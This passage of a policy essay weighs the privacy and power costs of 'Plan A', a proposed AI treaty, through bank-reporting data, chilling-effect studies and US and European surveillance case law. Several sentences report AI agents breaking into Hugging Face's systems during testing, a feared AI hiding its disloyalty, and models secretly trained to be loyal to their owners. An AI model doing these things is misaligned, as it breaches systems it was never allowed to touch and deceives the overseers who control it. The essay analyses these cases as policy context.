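|---|---|---|
| Ordinary card payments | The bank | After a legal demand, such as a subpoena |
| Cash transactions above $10,000 | The bank and FinCEN | Whenever an authorised user searches for official purposes |
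| ChatGPT conversations | OpenAI | When OpenAI reports a user, or after a legal demand |
| Remote users of chips exported to China | The exporter and the Commerce Department | Once the exporter applies for a licence |
| Locations of large chip clusters (proposed) | Governments and the treaty's technical body | At any time |
| Readable data-centre traffic (proposed) | The data-centre operator | For its own government, whenever domestic law allows; for a rival state, never if the design works |

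Access by a company is usually less dangerous than access by a state. OpenAI can close somebody's account, while a government can arrest her or refuse her a visa. But a company can later pass what it collects to the police. Alexander's chatbot and sandwich examples both begin with company access, and he moves quickly from there to the government.

It also matters whether officials have to justify a search in advance. To get a court order, an investigator must tell a judge whom she suspects and why, whereas an investigator with standing access can search first and find a reason afterwards.

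Section 314(a), a provision of American law, creates an intermediate arrangement. Investigators send FinCEN the names of people whom they reasonably suspect of terrorism or money laundering, and banks search their own records and report only the matches. In 2025, investigators made 1,065 such requests, covering 6,883 people, and received 64,259 matches. No judge approves these requests, but other customers' records stay with the bank. A treaty could likewise let data-centre operators keep their records and answer narrow questions about them.

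*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that the US government can already see what is happening in data centres whenever it wants. It adds that the president could take over an AI company under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on directing private industry for national defence, or use export controls to stop the company from releasing its models. On this view, network taps would spread power, because the public and foreign governments would see what the US government can see today. Alexander mentions that the US government recently placed a temporary ban on Anthropic's model Claude Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism.

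The government does have these powers, but one reader replied to the authors that using them would take a lot of political capital and that the government might lose in court. Under Plan A, the equipment would already be in place and in daily use, so officials would no longer need to overcome political or legal opposition to install it. Pointing to existing powers also does not answer Krier's objection that the verification system is designed to catch states that break the deal, not officials who abuse it. In the discussion below the reply, one of the authors conceded that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and called this "a genuine downside" for anyone who expects governments to do harm.

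### Whether the critics are inconsistent

A critic is inconsistent only if she accepts existing monitoring for reasons that would also justify Plan A's monitoring. Alexander shows at most that critics have been silent about the January rule, but they may dislike it or never have heard of it. Someone who shares Anthony's view of bank reports can consistently reject both systems. Alexander himself mentions the cryptocurrency movement, which tried to escape financial surveillance.

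Others accept bank reporting because they know money laundering happens, but doubt that anyone will soon build superintelligence. They disagree with Alexander about the danger, so comparing AI monitoring with bank reporting will not settle the dispute. He replies that the risk of technology companies gaining too much power is no longer speculative, but a critic may think ordinary competition law can deal with that risk.

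Alexander has a stronger point when he complains that critics rarely try to measure the harm. Anyone who calls a chip register a "global panopticon" should be able to say what it would reveal that 28 million bank reports a year do not. If Plan A consisted only of the register and data centre inspections, he would be right that its harm to privacy was small compared with that of the monitoring people already put up with.

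If existing monitoring is the benchmark for what is acceptable, each new system raises it. In 1992, a supporter of suspicious-activity reports could have said that banks already reported large cash transactions. A supporter of chip registers can now cite both kinds of report. If each new system is acceptable because it adds only a little to the last, people can end up with a level of monitoring that they would have refused if anyone had proposed it all at once. The growth of bank reporting since 1970 makes this a reasonable worry, although the fate of the company-ownership register shows that such growth isn't inevitable.

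Combining separate records can also reveal more than each does alone. GAO explains that agencies with their own copies of bank reports can combine them with other databases for more complex analysis. Suppose a doctoral student rents 1,000 H100s for a day. Her bank has a record of the payment, and under the MIRI agreement the technical body would have the notice of her training run and the government would have a file on her research. An official who could search all three would learn what she was working on, who paid for it and whom she worked with. A treaty could reduce this risk by forbidding governments to merge its records with others, but neither the MIRI agreement nor Alexander's account of Plan A includes such a rule.

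Existing monitoring may also be excessive, which would make it a poor standard for new monitoring. Alexander seems to partly agree, since he calls the present situation a "dystopia" while using it to argue that Plan A is mild.

### Whether monitoring changes what people do

Monitoring can restrict freedom even if officials never misuse a record, because people may avoid lawful things that they think would look bad. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. It is hard to measure because people rarely report what they have chosen not to read. Researchers got an unusual opportunity to measure it in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency collected.

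Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, compared views of 48 Wikipedia articles before and after the disclosures, from January 2012 to August 2014. He took the articles' subjects, such as al-Qaeda, dirty bombs and jihad, from a list of terms that the Department of Homeland Security watched for on social media. Views had risen to about three million a month by the time of the disclosures and fell to about 2.2 million within two months, a drop of nearly 30%. They had not fully recovered when the study ended. Views of a comparison group of articles about American security agencies fell much less.

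In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google's public data on the popularity of 282 search terms in the United States and other countries. They had people rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government. Searches for the riskiest terms fell by roughly 5% after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government surveillance.

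Neither study followed individual people, so both had to infer motives from totals. Interest in terrorism was unusually high in spring 2013, after the Boston Marathon bombing in April, so some of the drop on Wikipedia may have been a return to normal. Google's data show a term's share of searches, not how many people made them. Some users may have switched to a more private search engine and looked up the same things there. Both studies found a drop, but their estimates of 30% and 5% are too far apart to treat either as the size of the effect. In a 2025 book, also called *Chilling Effects*, Penney argues that fear of punishment is only part of the explanation, and that people who feel watched also conform to what they think others expect.

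These findings do not apply to a chip register, which would not record what anyone reads or writes. They are more relevant to a requirement that operators keep AI traffic for audits. People in 2013 reacted to news reports and mostly knew little about how the agency's systems worked. If newspapers reported that governments had tapped AI data centres, users might censor themselves even if the technology prevented inspectors from reading their words. But hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT although OpenAI screens their conversations, and the most cautious may already avoid certain subjects. If so, the treaty might change their behaviour very little.

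The studies are also a poor guide to how AI researchers would react. A Wikipedia reader in 2013 had little chance of being noticed. Under the MIRI agreement, a scientist would know that officials might interview her and that pursuing a banned topic could bring a severe penalty. She would have good reason to avoid permitted work close to the banned topics, particularly while the boundary was vague. This effect would be harder to measure than a drop in Wikipedia page views, because nobody counts the experiments that scientists decide not to run.

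## Whether people would be freer without a treaty

Another reason today's monitoring is a poor benchmark is that today's conditions will not last. If AI keeps improving, people's freedom in 2035 will depend partly on who controls it, whether or not states have signed a treaty. A treaty's effect on freedom is therefore the difference between how free people would be with it and without it in the same year. A treaty could leave people less free than they are now but freer than they would be without it.

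Defenders and critics of Plan A picture different futures. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sorts its scenarios by whether AI speeds up its own development or levels off into narrower tools, and by whether a single actor or many competitors control it. Defenders mostly expect fast progress that leaves a few people in control unless governments intervene. Critics tend to expect slower progress and more competition, so the treaty itself looks to them like the main threat.

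### How AI could concentrate power

Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez in October 2025 that in future "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans." If one to five companies led the field and each ran a million copies of its best one to three models, about ten models would decide almost everything. Whoever chose those models' values would hold the power, and Kokotajlo adds that nobody yet knows how to instil values reliably.

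Power today is unequal but much more widely spread than that. According to *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but more than two billion live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1% of world output. An 80,000 Hours interview with the article's author, Rose Hadshar, describes how American democracy could become hollow without a coup. In that scenario, voters who are growing richer keep electing whoever offers the best handouts, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

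A government could also use AI to escape its usual limits. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* warns that someone with privileged access to the AI systems inside the civil service and the police could overwhelm the institutions that normally prevent abuse. Surveillance is the simplest example. Suppose 100 million adults each write 1,000 words of messages a day. An officer who reads 200 words a minute for eight hours gets through 96,000 words, so reading everything would take about a million officers, and some would refuse or talk to the press. An AI system that read as well as an officer would make those officers unnecessary.

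Any of this could happen without a treaty. The Rutherford Institute's *The Rise of the Immortal Dictator*, a polemic from an American civil-liberties group, claims that AI surveillance is already eroding Fourth Amendment rights. FEPS's *The Open Future and its Enemies* (2026), from a European centre-left foundation, warns that autocrats have allied with the companies that develop and run AI. It could also happen without superintelligence. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* observes that newcomers once seemed likely to disrupt the AI market, but two years later the main players were still Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, the last two backed by older technology giants.

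These writers give good reasons to doubt that people would keep their present freedoms without a treaty, but they don't show that a treaty would help. A limit on training would not stop the police from using existing models to read messages, because both the MIRI agreement and Plan A would leave such models in use. A country would need domestic laws on what its officials may do to prevent that kind of surveillance.

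### Whether Plan A would spread power more widely

The AI Futures Project presents its plan partly as a remedy for concentrated power. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists spreading power across more companies and countries among the plan's aims. Kokotajlo, replying to the essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, claims that the possibilities for surveillance would be "even worse" under three alternatives his group considered. In thezvi's summary, Plan B has the United States sabotage its rivals' projects to buy time, Plan C has the leader use up its lead, and Plan D has everyone race to superintelligence. Kokotajlo excepts only Plan S, a near-total shutdown of AI development.

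Kokotajlo gives two reasons. Under Plan A, more companies in more countries would have leading AI, and the public would see how companies train it and how governments regulate it. We could therefore expect less abuse of power, but neither reason shows that anyone would collect less information. Under Plan D, no treaty would oblige operators to install network taps or keep their customers' traffic. A government might order them to anyway, but his claim about surveillance depends on a forecast that it would.

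His argument about hidden control is stronger. A company could secretly train a model to be loyal to the company's owners and then sell it to an army. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR staff member, argues that publishing the details of training would make this much harder. Without publication, the army might discover the problem only when it gave the model an order that the owners disliked.

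Plan S would protect AI users better. According to the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, governments could enforce a shutdown with declarations of computing capacity and physical inspections, without digital access to the machines. But a long shutdown would probably also require limits on research, and enforcing those could involve interviews and employment checks like the ones in the MIRI agreement. Plan S might therefore protect many users while subjecting a smaller number of scientists to closer monitoring.

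Governments might drop Plan A's privacy protections, and one commenter on the essay argues more broadly that whoever carried out any plan short of Plan S would rationally choose a version that kept power in their own hands. But people who controlled powerful AI without a treaty would face the same temptation, and Plan A would at least let outsiders see more of what they were doing.

Plan A would not restore people's leverage as workers. In its scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and a state dividend supports the rest. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that companies would not be able to manipulate elections, because many would sell similar AI and the public would know what was in it, as with ingredients on a food label. But people without jobs cannot strike, and voters who live on a dividend could become as complacent as those in Hadshar's story. Plan A relies on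 rivalry between companies and countries to replace the pressure workers can apply now.

Without a treaty, the state might also become much stronger. A reader of the announcement of *AI 2040: Plan A* points out that the scenario never considers a US government that takes over the AI companies. The reader thinks candidates competing to sound tough on AI might promise a takeover, and recalls that the country once banned alcohol. Americans would then face the concentration of state power that critics fear from a treaty, but without the plan's published research or foreign inspectors.

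### The case against giving the state more power

Krier accepts that commercial concentration is bad but considers the state more dangerous. In a passage quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, he writes that "the machinery of the state" made past horrors possible more often than commerce did. He argues that moving control from companies to governments only changes who has it, and that Plan A would build what a repressive government needs.

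History supports Krier. The regimes that killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century had armies, secret police and prisons, which few companies have ever had. Kokotajlo would reply that companies may soon have something comparable. He told Rodriguez and Cox that a president could hardly use nuclear weapons to become dictator of the United States, but that superintelligence would be effective in domestic political struggles, as in everything else. If he is right, both companies and governments will become more dangerous than they have ever been, which makes Krier's preference for spreading power among many institutions more important.

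Krier would let societies proceed by trial and error, with precautions against narrow dangers such as biological weapons. The AI Futures Project answers that this amounts to Plan D. That is somewhat unfair, since Krier agrees that governments could demand much more transparency from AI companies and wants competing or distributed institutions to deal with the problems. But he offers no way to stop companies or countries from racing each other, the danger Plan A was written to address.

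Ramez Naam mainly objects that nobody has shown the danger to be real. thezvi quotes him as saying he would change his mind if he saw evidence that AI could improve very rapidly, that people could lose control of it, and that it might plausibly want to harm them. He thinks returns on AI research diminish too steeply for AI to rapidly become far more capable just by improving its own software. According to thezvi, the AI Futures Project's scenarios do not depend on software alone.

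There is already some evidence for Naam's second condition. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that a leading developer can lose control of its agents, but it provides little evidence about whether AI will improve explosively.

Naam accepts that Plan A is meant to prevent authoritarianism but calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian". He would prefer independent audits and a division of power among private companies and governments. In reply, thezvi accuses him of comparing Plan A with a world in which AI advances at full speed and nothing goes seriously wrong. Naam doesn't expect such rapid progress, so the criticism is unfair to him, though it would be fair to someone who did.

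In a comment quoted by thezvi, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok opposes big sacrifices of property rights, and the transfer of a lot of power to new institutions, without "an extremely clear vision of the risks and solutions at hand." He asks what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about how to make Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model from 2026, safe. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, replies that under the plan developers would continue quickly until AI matched top human experts, and only then pause. His reply addresses the worry about pausing too early but not the worry about new institutions, which governments would create years before the pause.

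People can also lose freedom if governments wait until the danger is clear. thezvi recalls that during the Covid pandemic, governments that had barely prepared closed businesses and kept people at home over a disease with a low single-digit percent chance of killing them. A government surprised by an AI disaster might improvise restrictions harsher than those in any published plan.

Some protections against concentrated power do not require a treaty. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* proposes, among other remedies, rules on the legitimate use of AI, technical measures to enforce them, and wider access to AI's capabilities. Fisher's *Liberty by Design* argues that the United States should automate its government to stay ahead of China, but should also strengthen its checks and balances on the assumption that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant. If governments adopted such protections,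 people would have less to fear from a future without a treaty, though a treaty would also be safer.

### A worked comparison

The disagreement becomes clearer as a simple calculation. A treaty is worth its cost if:

p × r × L > c + (q₁ − q₀) × A

- p is the chance of an AI catastrophe without the treaty, and r is the share of that chance the treaty removes
- L is the loss if the catastrophe happens
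- c is the certain cost of the treaty, such as permits and abandoned research
- q₁ and q₀ are the chances of grave abuse by a state with and without the treaty
- A is the harm that such abuse would do

The left side is the harm that the treaty can be expected to prevent, and the right side is the harm that it can be expected to cause. Suppose that a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, grave state abuse as 50 and the certain cost as 1. Suppose also that the treaty removes 30% of the danger and raises the chance of abuse by five percentage points. These numbers are invented and serve only to show how the parts fit together. The treaty breaks even when:

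p = (1 + 0.05 × 50) ÷ (0.3 × 100) ≈ 12%

Someone who accepted the other numbers would favour the treaty if she put the chance of catastrophe above 12%, and oppose it if she put it lower. The next table shows how this break-even point changes if the treaty affects abuse differently or works half as well.

| Change in the chance of state abuse | Break-even p if the treaty removes 30% of the danger | Break-even p if it removes 15% |
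|---|---|---|
| 20 points higher | 37% | 73% |
| 5 points higher | 12% | 23% |
| No change | 3% | 7% |
| 5 points lower | Worth it at any p | Worth it at any p |

The last row represents Kokotajlo's view that Plan A would make abuse less likely. If he is right, the treaty is worth having for freedom alone, even if superintelligence never arrives. Krier would choose one of the upper rows. Naam could reject the treaty without deciding how likely abuse is, because if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the expected benefit of 0.3 is smaller than the certain loss alone.

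Kokotajlo's estimates are at the other extreme. He thinks it "more likely than not" that AI systems would turn on people under current conditions, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if states adopt Plan A. If the first figure is 50%, Plan A removes 70% of the danger. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the treaty would be worth having even if it raised the chance of grave state abuse by 68 percentage points. Someone with these beliefs could accept almost any monitoring power as the lesser evil, which is a good reason not to let the people most afraid of AI decide alone what powers a treaty grants.

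The treaty might also fail. Friedman reports that Plan A puts the chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. If a treaty in that condition removed none of the danger, the break-even point in the main example would rise from 12% to about 22%. Kokotajlo worries that a collapse could increase the danger, because countries would resume the race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power. Plan A therefore calls for them to destroy the new data centres if the deal breaks down.

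Some objections to a treaty do not fit into the formula. Many people believe that a government should not search homes or ban books just because the expected benefits outweigh the harm. For them, some rights limit what a treaty may do, however large p is. The formula also adds everyone's losses together, so the average loss can be small even when a few thousand scientists bear a heavy burden. It compares the treaty only with having no treaty, whereas Naam and Krier would compare it with other safeguards.

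The two kinds of risk can overlap. If a president used superintelligence to end American democracy, that would be both an AI catastrophe and grave state abuse, and anyone using the formula would need to count it only once. Stricter monitoring could also make the treaty more effective and abuse more likely, so r and q₁ may rise together.

The formula assumes that states adopt the treaty as written, which its authors consider unlikely. Friedman says individual authors put the chance of Plan A at 3% to 15%, while Rodriguez and Cox give 5% to 20% for Plan A or something like it. Supporters who campaign for the whole plan might get its monitoring without its transparency, and the chance of abuse could then be much higher than they estimated.

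### Agreeing in advance on warning signs

Vitalik Buterin is unsure which future to expect. In posts that thezvi quotes, he writes that he would side with Plan A's critics if he were confident that AI is an ordinary technology, and would be closer to the plan's authors if he were confident that superintelligence would arrive in 2030. Even Alexander's support is conditional. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that if AI will bring only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, "then I'm wrong about everything".

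Uncertainty alone does not prove the critics right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Buterin gave each future an even chance, with a 1% risk of catastrophe in the first and 40% in the second. The average risk would be 20.5%, well above the 12% in the example. But there would also be an even chance that people had given up some freedom to prevent a danger that was never serious.

Buterin would start with work that is useful in either future, such as more secure hardware and better protection against pandemics. He also proposes that the two sides agree now on events that would make them much more open to a slowdown or pause. His examples are a super-pandemic, unemployment above 25%, or something involving "slaughterbots" (small autonomous weapons). Critics could accept the deal because they expect few of these events, and people who fear AI could accept it because they expect many.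 The restrictions would apply only if there were evidence of serious danger.

In response, thezvi asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would expect people to keep it. He says people have already crossed many supposed red lines in AI with almost no hesitation. Formal treaties do not always last either. Alexander notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years, and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. An informal understanding between commentators would be even weaker, and Buterin admits his idea is probably naive.

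Choosing the events is also difficult. Unemployment could pass 25% because AI works well and does what people ask, and in Plan A's own hopeful scenario a far larger share of people have no jobs. A more dangerous possibility is that none of Buterin's events happens in time, because, as Kokotajlo fears, a capable AI system could hide its disloyalty until it no longer needed to. An earlier warning sign might be AI doing most of the work of AI research. But governments could detect that only if companies reported it or let inspectors check, so even a wait-and-see agreement would require some monitoring from the start.

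It would also require preparation. Alexander estimates that the technology for verifying Plan A would take one or two years to prepare, and Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will have fully automated its own research by the end of 2028. Governments might finish too late if they waited for a warning sign before building the equipment, but building it in advance would mean they had it even if the sign never came.

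## Courts and oversight bodies inside a democracy

The network-tap design protects users mainly from a rival state. If governments built verification equipment before they were sure they needed it, people would therefore depend on domestic courts and watchdogs to stop officials from misusing it. American judges have reviewed inspections of businesses since the 1960s, and several bodies have supervised one large surveillance programme since 2008, so there is a record to judge by.

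### Four chances to stop an abuse

Suppose an official wants to read what our tenant wrote to a chatbot about her landlord. A judge could refuse permission beforehand. Rules could limit what the official searches for and how long she keeps it. An auditor could check the official's searches afterwards, and if all of that failed, the tenant could go to court for a remedy.

Approval before collection works only if whoever decides is independent of the agency, hears the facts that count against the request, and can refuse it. The request also has to be specific, because a judge asked to approve "monitoring of AI companies" can't tell whose messages will be collected.

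Limits during collection work best when software enforces them, because a rule in a manual depends on thousands of employees remembering it. An audit needs a complete log that the people being audited cannot edit or bypass, and an auditor who is allowed to see secret files and publish what she finds.

To seek a remedy, the tenant has to know that something happened. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged Section 702, the American law on collecting foreigners' messages. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because they could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. A court must also be able to order something useful, such as deletion, compensation or the exclusion of evidence from a trial.

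### When inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable" searches. Police usually need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime in a particular place. An inspector who visits every restaurant in a city has no such reason to suspect any of them, so courts have had to adapt the rule.

In Camara v. Municipal Court (1967), a San Francisco tenant had refused to let housing inspectors into his home without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled for him but made such warrants easy to get. The city had to show only that it chose buildings by reasonable standards, such as their age or the time since the last inspection. The court applied the same rule to a locked warehouse in See v. City of Seattle, decided the same day.

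Some businesses lose even this protection. In New York v. Burger (1987), the court let police inspect a car junkyard without a warrant because the trade was "closely regulated". The court allows such inspections only if the government has a substantial interest in regulating the business, surprise inspections are necessary, and the law limits inspectors' discretion about when and what they search.

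A government could argue that AI data centres meet these conditions, since a treaty would regulate them heavily and a warning might let a cheat hide the evidence. But in City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the court said it had recognised only four industries as closely regulated: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. It refused to add hotels. Los Angeles police could demand a hotel's guest list on the spot and arrest an owner who refused. The court held, five to four, that the owner must first have a chance to challenge the demand before a neutral decision-maker.

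Congress could avoid the argument by requiring warrants, as it did for chemical weapons inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, the government first asks a plant's owner to consent to a visit by international inspectors. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government applies for an administrative warrant. It must show a judge that the plant is subject to inspection and set out the purpose and limits of the visit. If another country has accused the United States of cheating at the site and the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause.

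The Act also guards against function creep. An FBI agent accompanies each inspection team, but the Act bars staff of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies from joining, so they cannot use a weapons inspection to look for environmental or safety violations.

This procedure would suit routine visits to data centres, but it would be harder to use for inspections of suspected secret sites. The parallel draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a government 24 hours to open such a site. A judge can issue a warrant in that time, but would want to know why the site was suspected. The accusing state might have learned about it from an intercepted call or a spy, and might refuse to show an American judge the evidence.

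### What a treaty cannot override

If the judge refused the warrant, the government could not use the treaty to search anyway. The leading case is Reid v. Covert (1957). Military courts had tried two women without juries for killing their husbands, American servicemen stationed in England and Japan, and the government defended the trials partly by citing agreements with those countries. Justice Hugo Black, writing for four justices, wrote that no agreement with a foreign nation could free Congress or any other branch from the Constitution's limits. Two more justices agreed with the result on narrower grounds, and later courts have treated Black's point about treaties as settled.

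The United States could still be in breach of the treaty, because other countries do not have to accept an American judge's ruling as an excuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by requiring an accused state to give the greatest access it can, "taking into account any constitutional obligations" on searches and property. Such a clause protects owners, but it also gives a state that wants to cheat a respectable reason to delay. If an American judge refused access, China might well suspect that the refusal suited the US government.

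Constitutional limits would also apply to the MIRI agreement's interviews with scientists. If restricted research were a crime, an American scientist could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate her. The government could still compel her to talk by promising not to use her answers against her. The Supreme Court held in United States v. Balsys (1998) that a witness cannot refuse to answer because she fears prosecution abroad. If a Chinese official were in the room, she would have to rely on the treaty to stop China from using what she said.

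### Chips, data centres and homes

A chip register would probably survive a legal challenge. American companies already have to report much to the government, and the Supreme Court upheld the bank-reporting law in 1974. A list of serial numbers and locations reveals little about anyone's private life. Under Patel, Congress would have to let owners contest a demand for records before they faced a penalty. The person who bought two H100s for a home workshop would have a slightly better argument than a cloud company, because the record would show what someone had at home.

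Routine visits to data centres would probably be lawful with an administrative warrant, and perhaps without one if Congress made access a condition of a licence. Permanent inspectors and cameras would be harder to defend on the basis of Camara, which concerned occasional visits. The nuclear industry accepts resident inspectors as part of its licences, but nuclear power stations have always been licensed. A university that bought its cluster before the treaty could argue that it never agreed to such terms.

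Homes have the strongest protection. An inspector with a tip about chips in somebody's garage would need a criminal warrant, and might need one even to gather evidence from the street. In Kyllo v. United States (2001), the Supreme Court held that federal agents conducted a search when they pointed a thermal camera at a house to detect the heat of marijuana grow lamps. A hidden cluster also gives off heat, so agents could not legally scan a neighbourhood for one.

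It is less clear how courts would treat electricity records. In 2018, a federal appeals court held that a city in Illinois was conducting a search when it read residents' smart meters every 15 minutes, because the readings showed what people did at home. But the court found the search reasonable, partly because the city was running a utility and not looking for crimes. A court might rule differently if a treaty inspector obtained the same readings.

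### Chatbot conversations

For decades, American courts have applied the third-party doctrine, under which a person who gives information to a company loses constitutional protection for that information if the government obtains it from the company. Courts developed the rule for bank records and lists of dialled telephone numbers. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine to a week of location records from a mobile phone.

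The Supreme Court went further in June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case that began with the robbery of a credit union in Virginia. Police had a warrant requiring Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the building. Six of the nine justices decided that obtaining the data was a search, even though it covered only about two hours. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, compared a location log to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are on Google's servers.

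A chatbot conversation is at least as much like a private document as a location log is, so courts would probably require a warrant before officials could read a particular person's chats. WilmerHale, a law firm that advises technology companies on police demands for data, expects courts to give more protection to material that users treat as their own or that reveals their personal activities (*The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, 2026). The firm also notes that a statute already requires warrants for stored content, though Congress could amend it to carry out a treaty.

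The ruling covers only location data. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that the majority's reasoning might extend to shopping and search histories, which he thinks the third-party doctrine still leaves unprotected. Fallon, a lawyer who writes on data privacy, notes that Pennsylvania's highest court had recently ruled that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. Many questions to a chatbot look just like searches. OpenAI's staff may also read conversations that its software flags, and a government could argue that users know this.

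Random checks inside a sealed facility raise a different question, because no person would read the text unless something went wrong. The government's best precedents involve police dogs. The Supreme Court held in Illinois v. Caballes (2005) that letting a trained dog sniff a car during a traffic stop was not a search, because the dog could reveal only illegal drugs, which nobody has a right to hide. A computer that reported only treaty violations might seem similar. But Kagan wrote in Chatrie that whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds," and the computer would have to process the whole conversation to check for violations.

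Even if the checks counted as searches, a court might allow them without suspicion if they had a purpose other than ordinary policing. The Supreme Court has approved roadside checkpoints for drunk drivers, which protect people on the road, but rejected checkpoints meant to find drugs. By that logic, random sampling to verify a training limit has a fair chance of surviving a legal challenge. If the government also used the samples to catch fraudsters or drug dealers, it would weaken its legal case and put users' privacy at risk.

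The operator's archive of past traffic would be the hardest part to defend. In Chatrie, the government argued that two hours of data was too little to matter. The court replied that a short extract offers little protection when officials can pick the most revealing hours from a database that covers everything.

In July 2025, Google ended the problem for its own users by moving their location histories from its servers to their phones. It says it can no longer answer such warrants. Under a treaty that required operators to keep traffic, an AI provider could not protect its users this way.

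Chatrie may gain nothing from his victory. The trial judge had already found the warrant unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the search was reasonable. Google arguably protected customers better than the magistrate who signed the warrant. Police first asked for more data on all 19 devices the warrant had turned up, and narrowed the request to nine only because Google insisted.

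### The European test of proportionality

European judges apply Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence. A government may interfere with these only if a clear law allows it, the interference has a legitimate aim such as national security, and it is "necessary in a democratic society". Judges take "necessary" to mean that the measure meets a pressing need and is proportionate to it, so they consider whether something less intrusive would have worked.

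The European Court of Human Rights applied this test to mass surveillance in Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom (2021). Campaigners had sued after Edward Snowden revealed that British intelligence was intercepting traffic on internet cables in bulk. The court accepted that a state may do this to detect unknown threats. It divided the process into four stages: collecting and briefly storing the traffic, searching it with chosen terms, having analysts read the results, and keeping or sharing what they found. The interference begins at the first stage and grows at each later one.

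The court therefore required "end-to-end safeguards". Somebody independent of the government must authorise the operation at the start, the agency must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage, and an independent body must supervise the work and review it afterwards. It found that the United Kingdom had broken Article 8 because a minister alone approved the warrants, the applications did not describe the kinds of search terms to be used, and analysts could search for a named person without special internal permission.

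The network tap fits this pattern closely. Recording the tenant's letter would count as an interference even if nobody opened it, and sampling, rerunning and investigating would each need separate justification. A government would struggle to explain why operators had to keep everyone's conversations for years if it could draw a sample within hours and delete the rest. It would also struggle to justify collecting readable text to enforce a training limit if activity data would be enough.

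A later case suggests how the court might view the archive. In Podchasov v. Russia (2024), it ruled against a Russian law that made messaging services keep the content of all messages for six months and help the security services decrypt them. Defenders of a sealed facility could argue that their system is different, because Russian officials could get at those messages with few safeguards. The United States and China don't belong to the Convention, but Britain, France and the Netherlands do, so the ruling would matter for a data centre in any of those three countries. Their governments could not claim that a treaty with Washington and Beijing excused them from their duties under the Convention.

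### How Section 702 works

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. If an American writes to one of those foreigners, her messages enter the database too, and officials may later search it for her name. Like treaty monitoring, this surveillance is secret, technical and aimed mainly at foreigners. Both also depend on companies' cooperation and collect the messages of people who are not suspected of anything.

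The Chief Justice selects the eleven federal judges who make up the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The court usually hears only the government, though it can appoint outside experts to argue for privacy. Once a year it reviews the categories of information the agencies want and the rules for choosing targets and searching the results, but it does not approve the targets themselves. The categories are currently foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and the drug trade.

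Section 702 has too many targets for individual approval to be practical. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that coordinates the American intelligence agencies, estimates that the agencies chose 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025. Under the parts of the Act that require an individual court order, there were 606 targets, of whom 49 were Americans or permanent residents.

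The judges do sometimes refuse. In February 2025, the court rejected the plan to add the drug trade because two agencies' rules did not protect information about Americans strictly enough. The government rewrote the rules and got approval seven weeks later. The court's oversight usefully improved the written rules, but it depends largely on the agencies to find out whether their staff follow them.

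### The searches for Americans

The table shows the number of targets and the number of different terms, such as names and addresses, that the FBI used to search for Americans. The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from the ODNI report. The FBI's 2022 figure comes from *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, and the rest come from earlier editions of the annual report.

| Year | Foreign targets | FBI search terms for Americans |
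|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 232,432 | about 3 million |
| 2022 | 246,073 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 268,590 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 291,824 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 349,823 | 7,413 |

The FBI counts its years from December to November. More than half of the 2021 total came from one effort to find potential victims of foreign hackers. One person can also account for several terms, such as a name and two email addresses.

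Many of the earlier searches broke the rules. In 2023, the government released a court opinion describing more than 278,000 improper FBI searches over several years. FBI staff had looked up people arrested at the racial-justice protests of 2020 and people linked to the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. One analyst searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, supposedly to look for foreign influence. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had a strong enough foreign connection to justify a search. Another opinion described searches for a US senator and for a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief.

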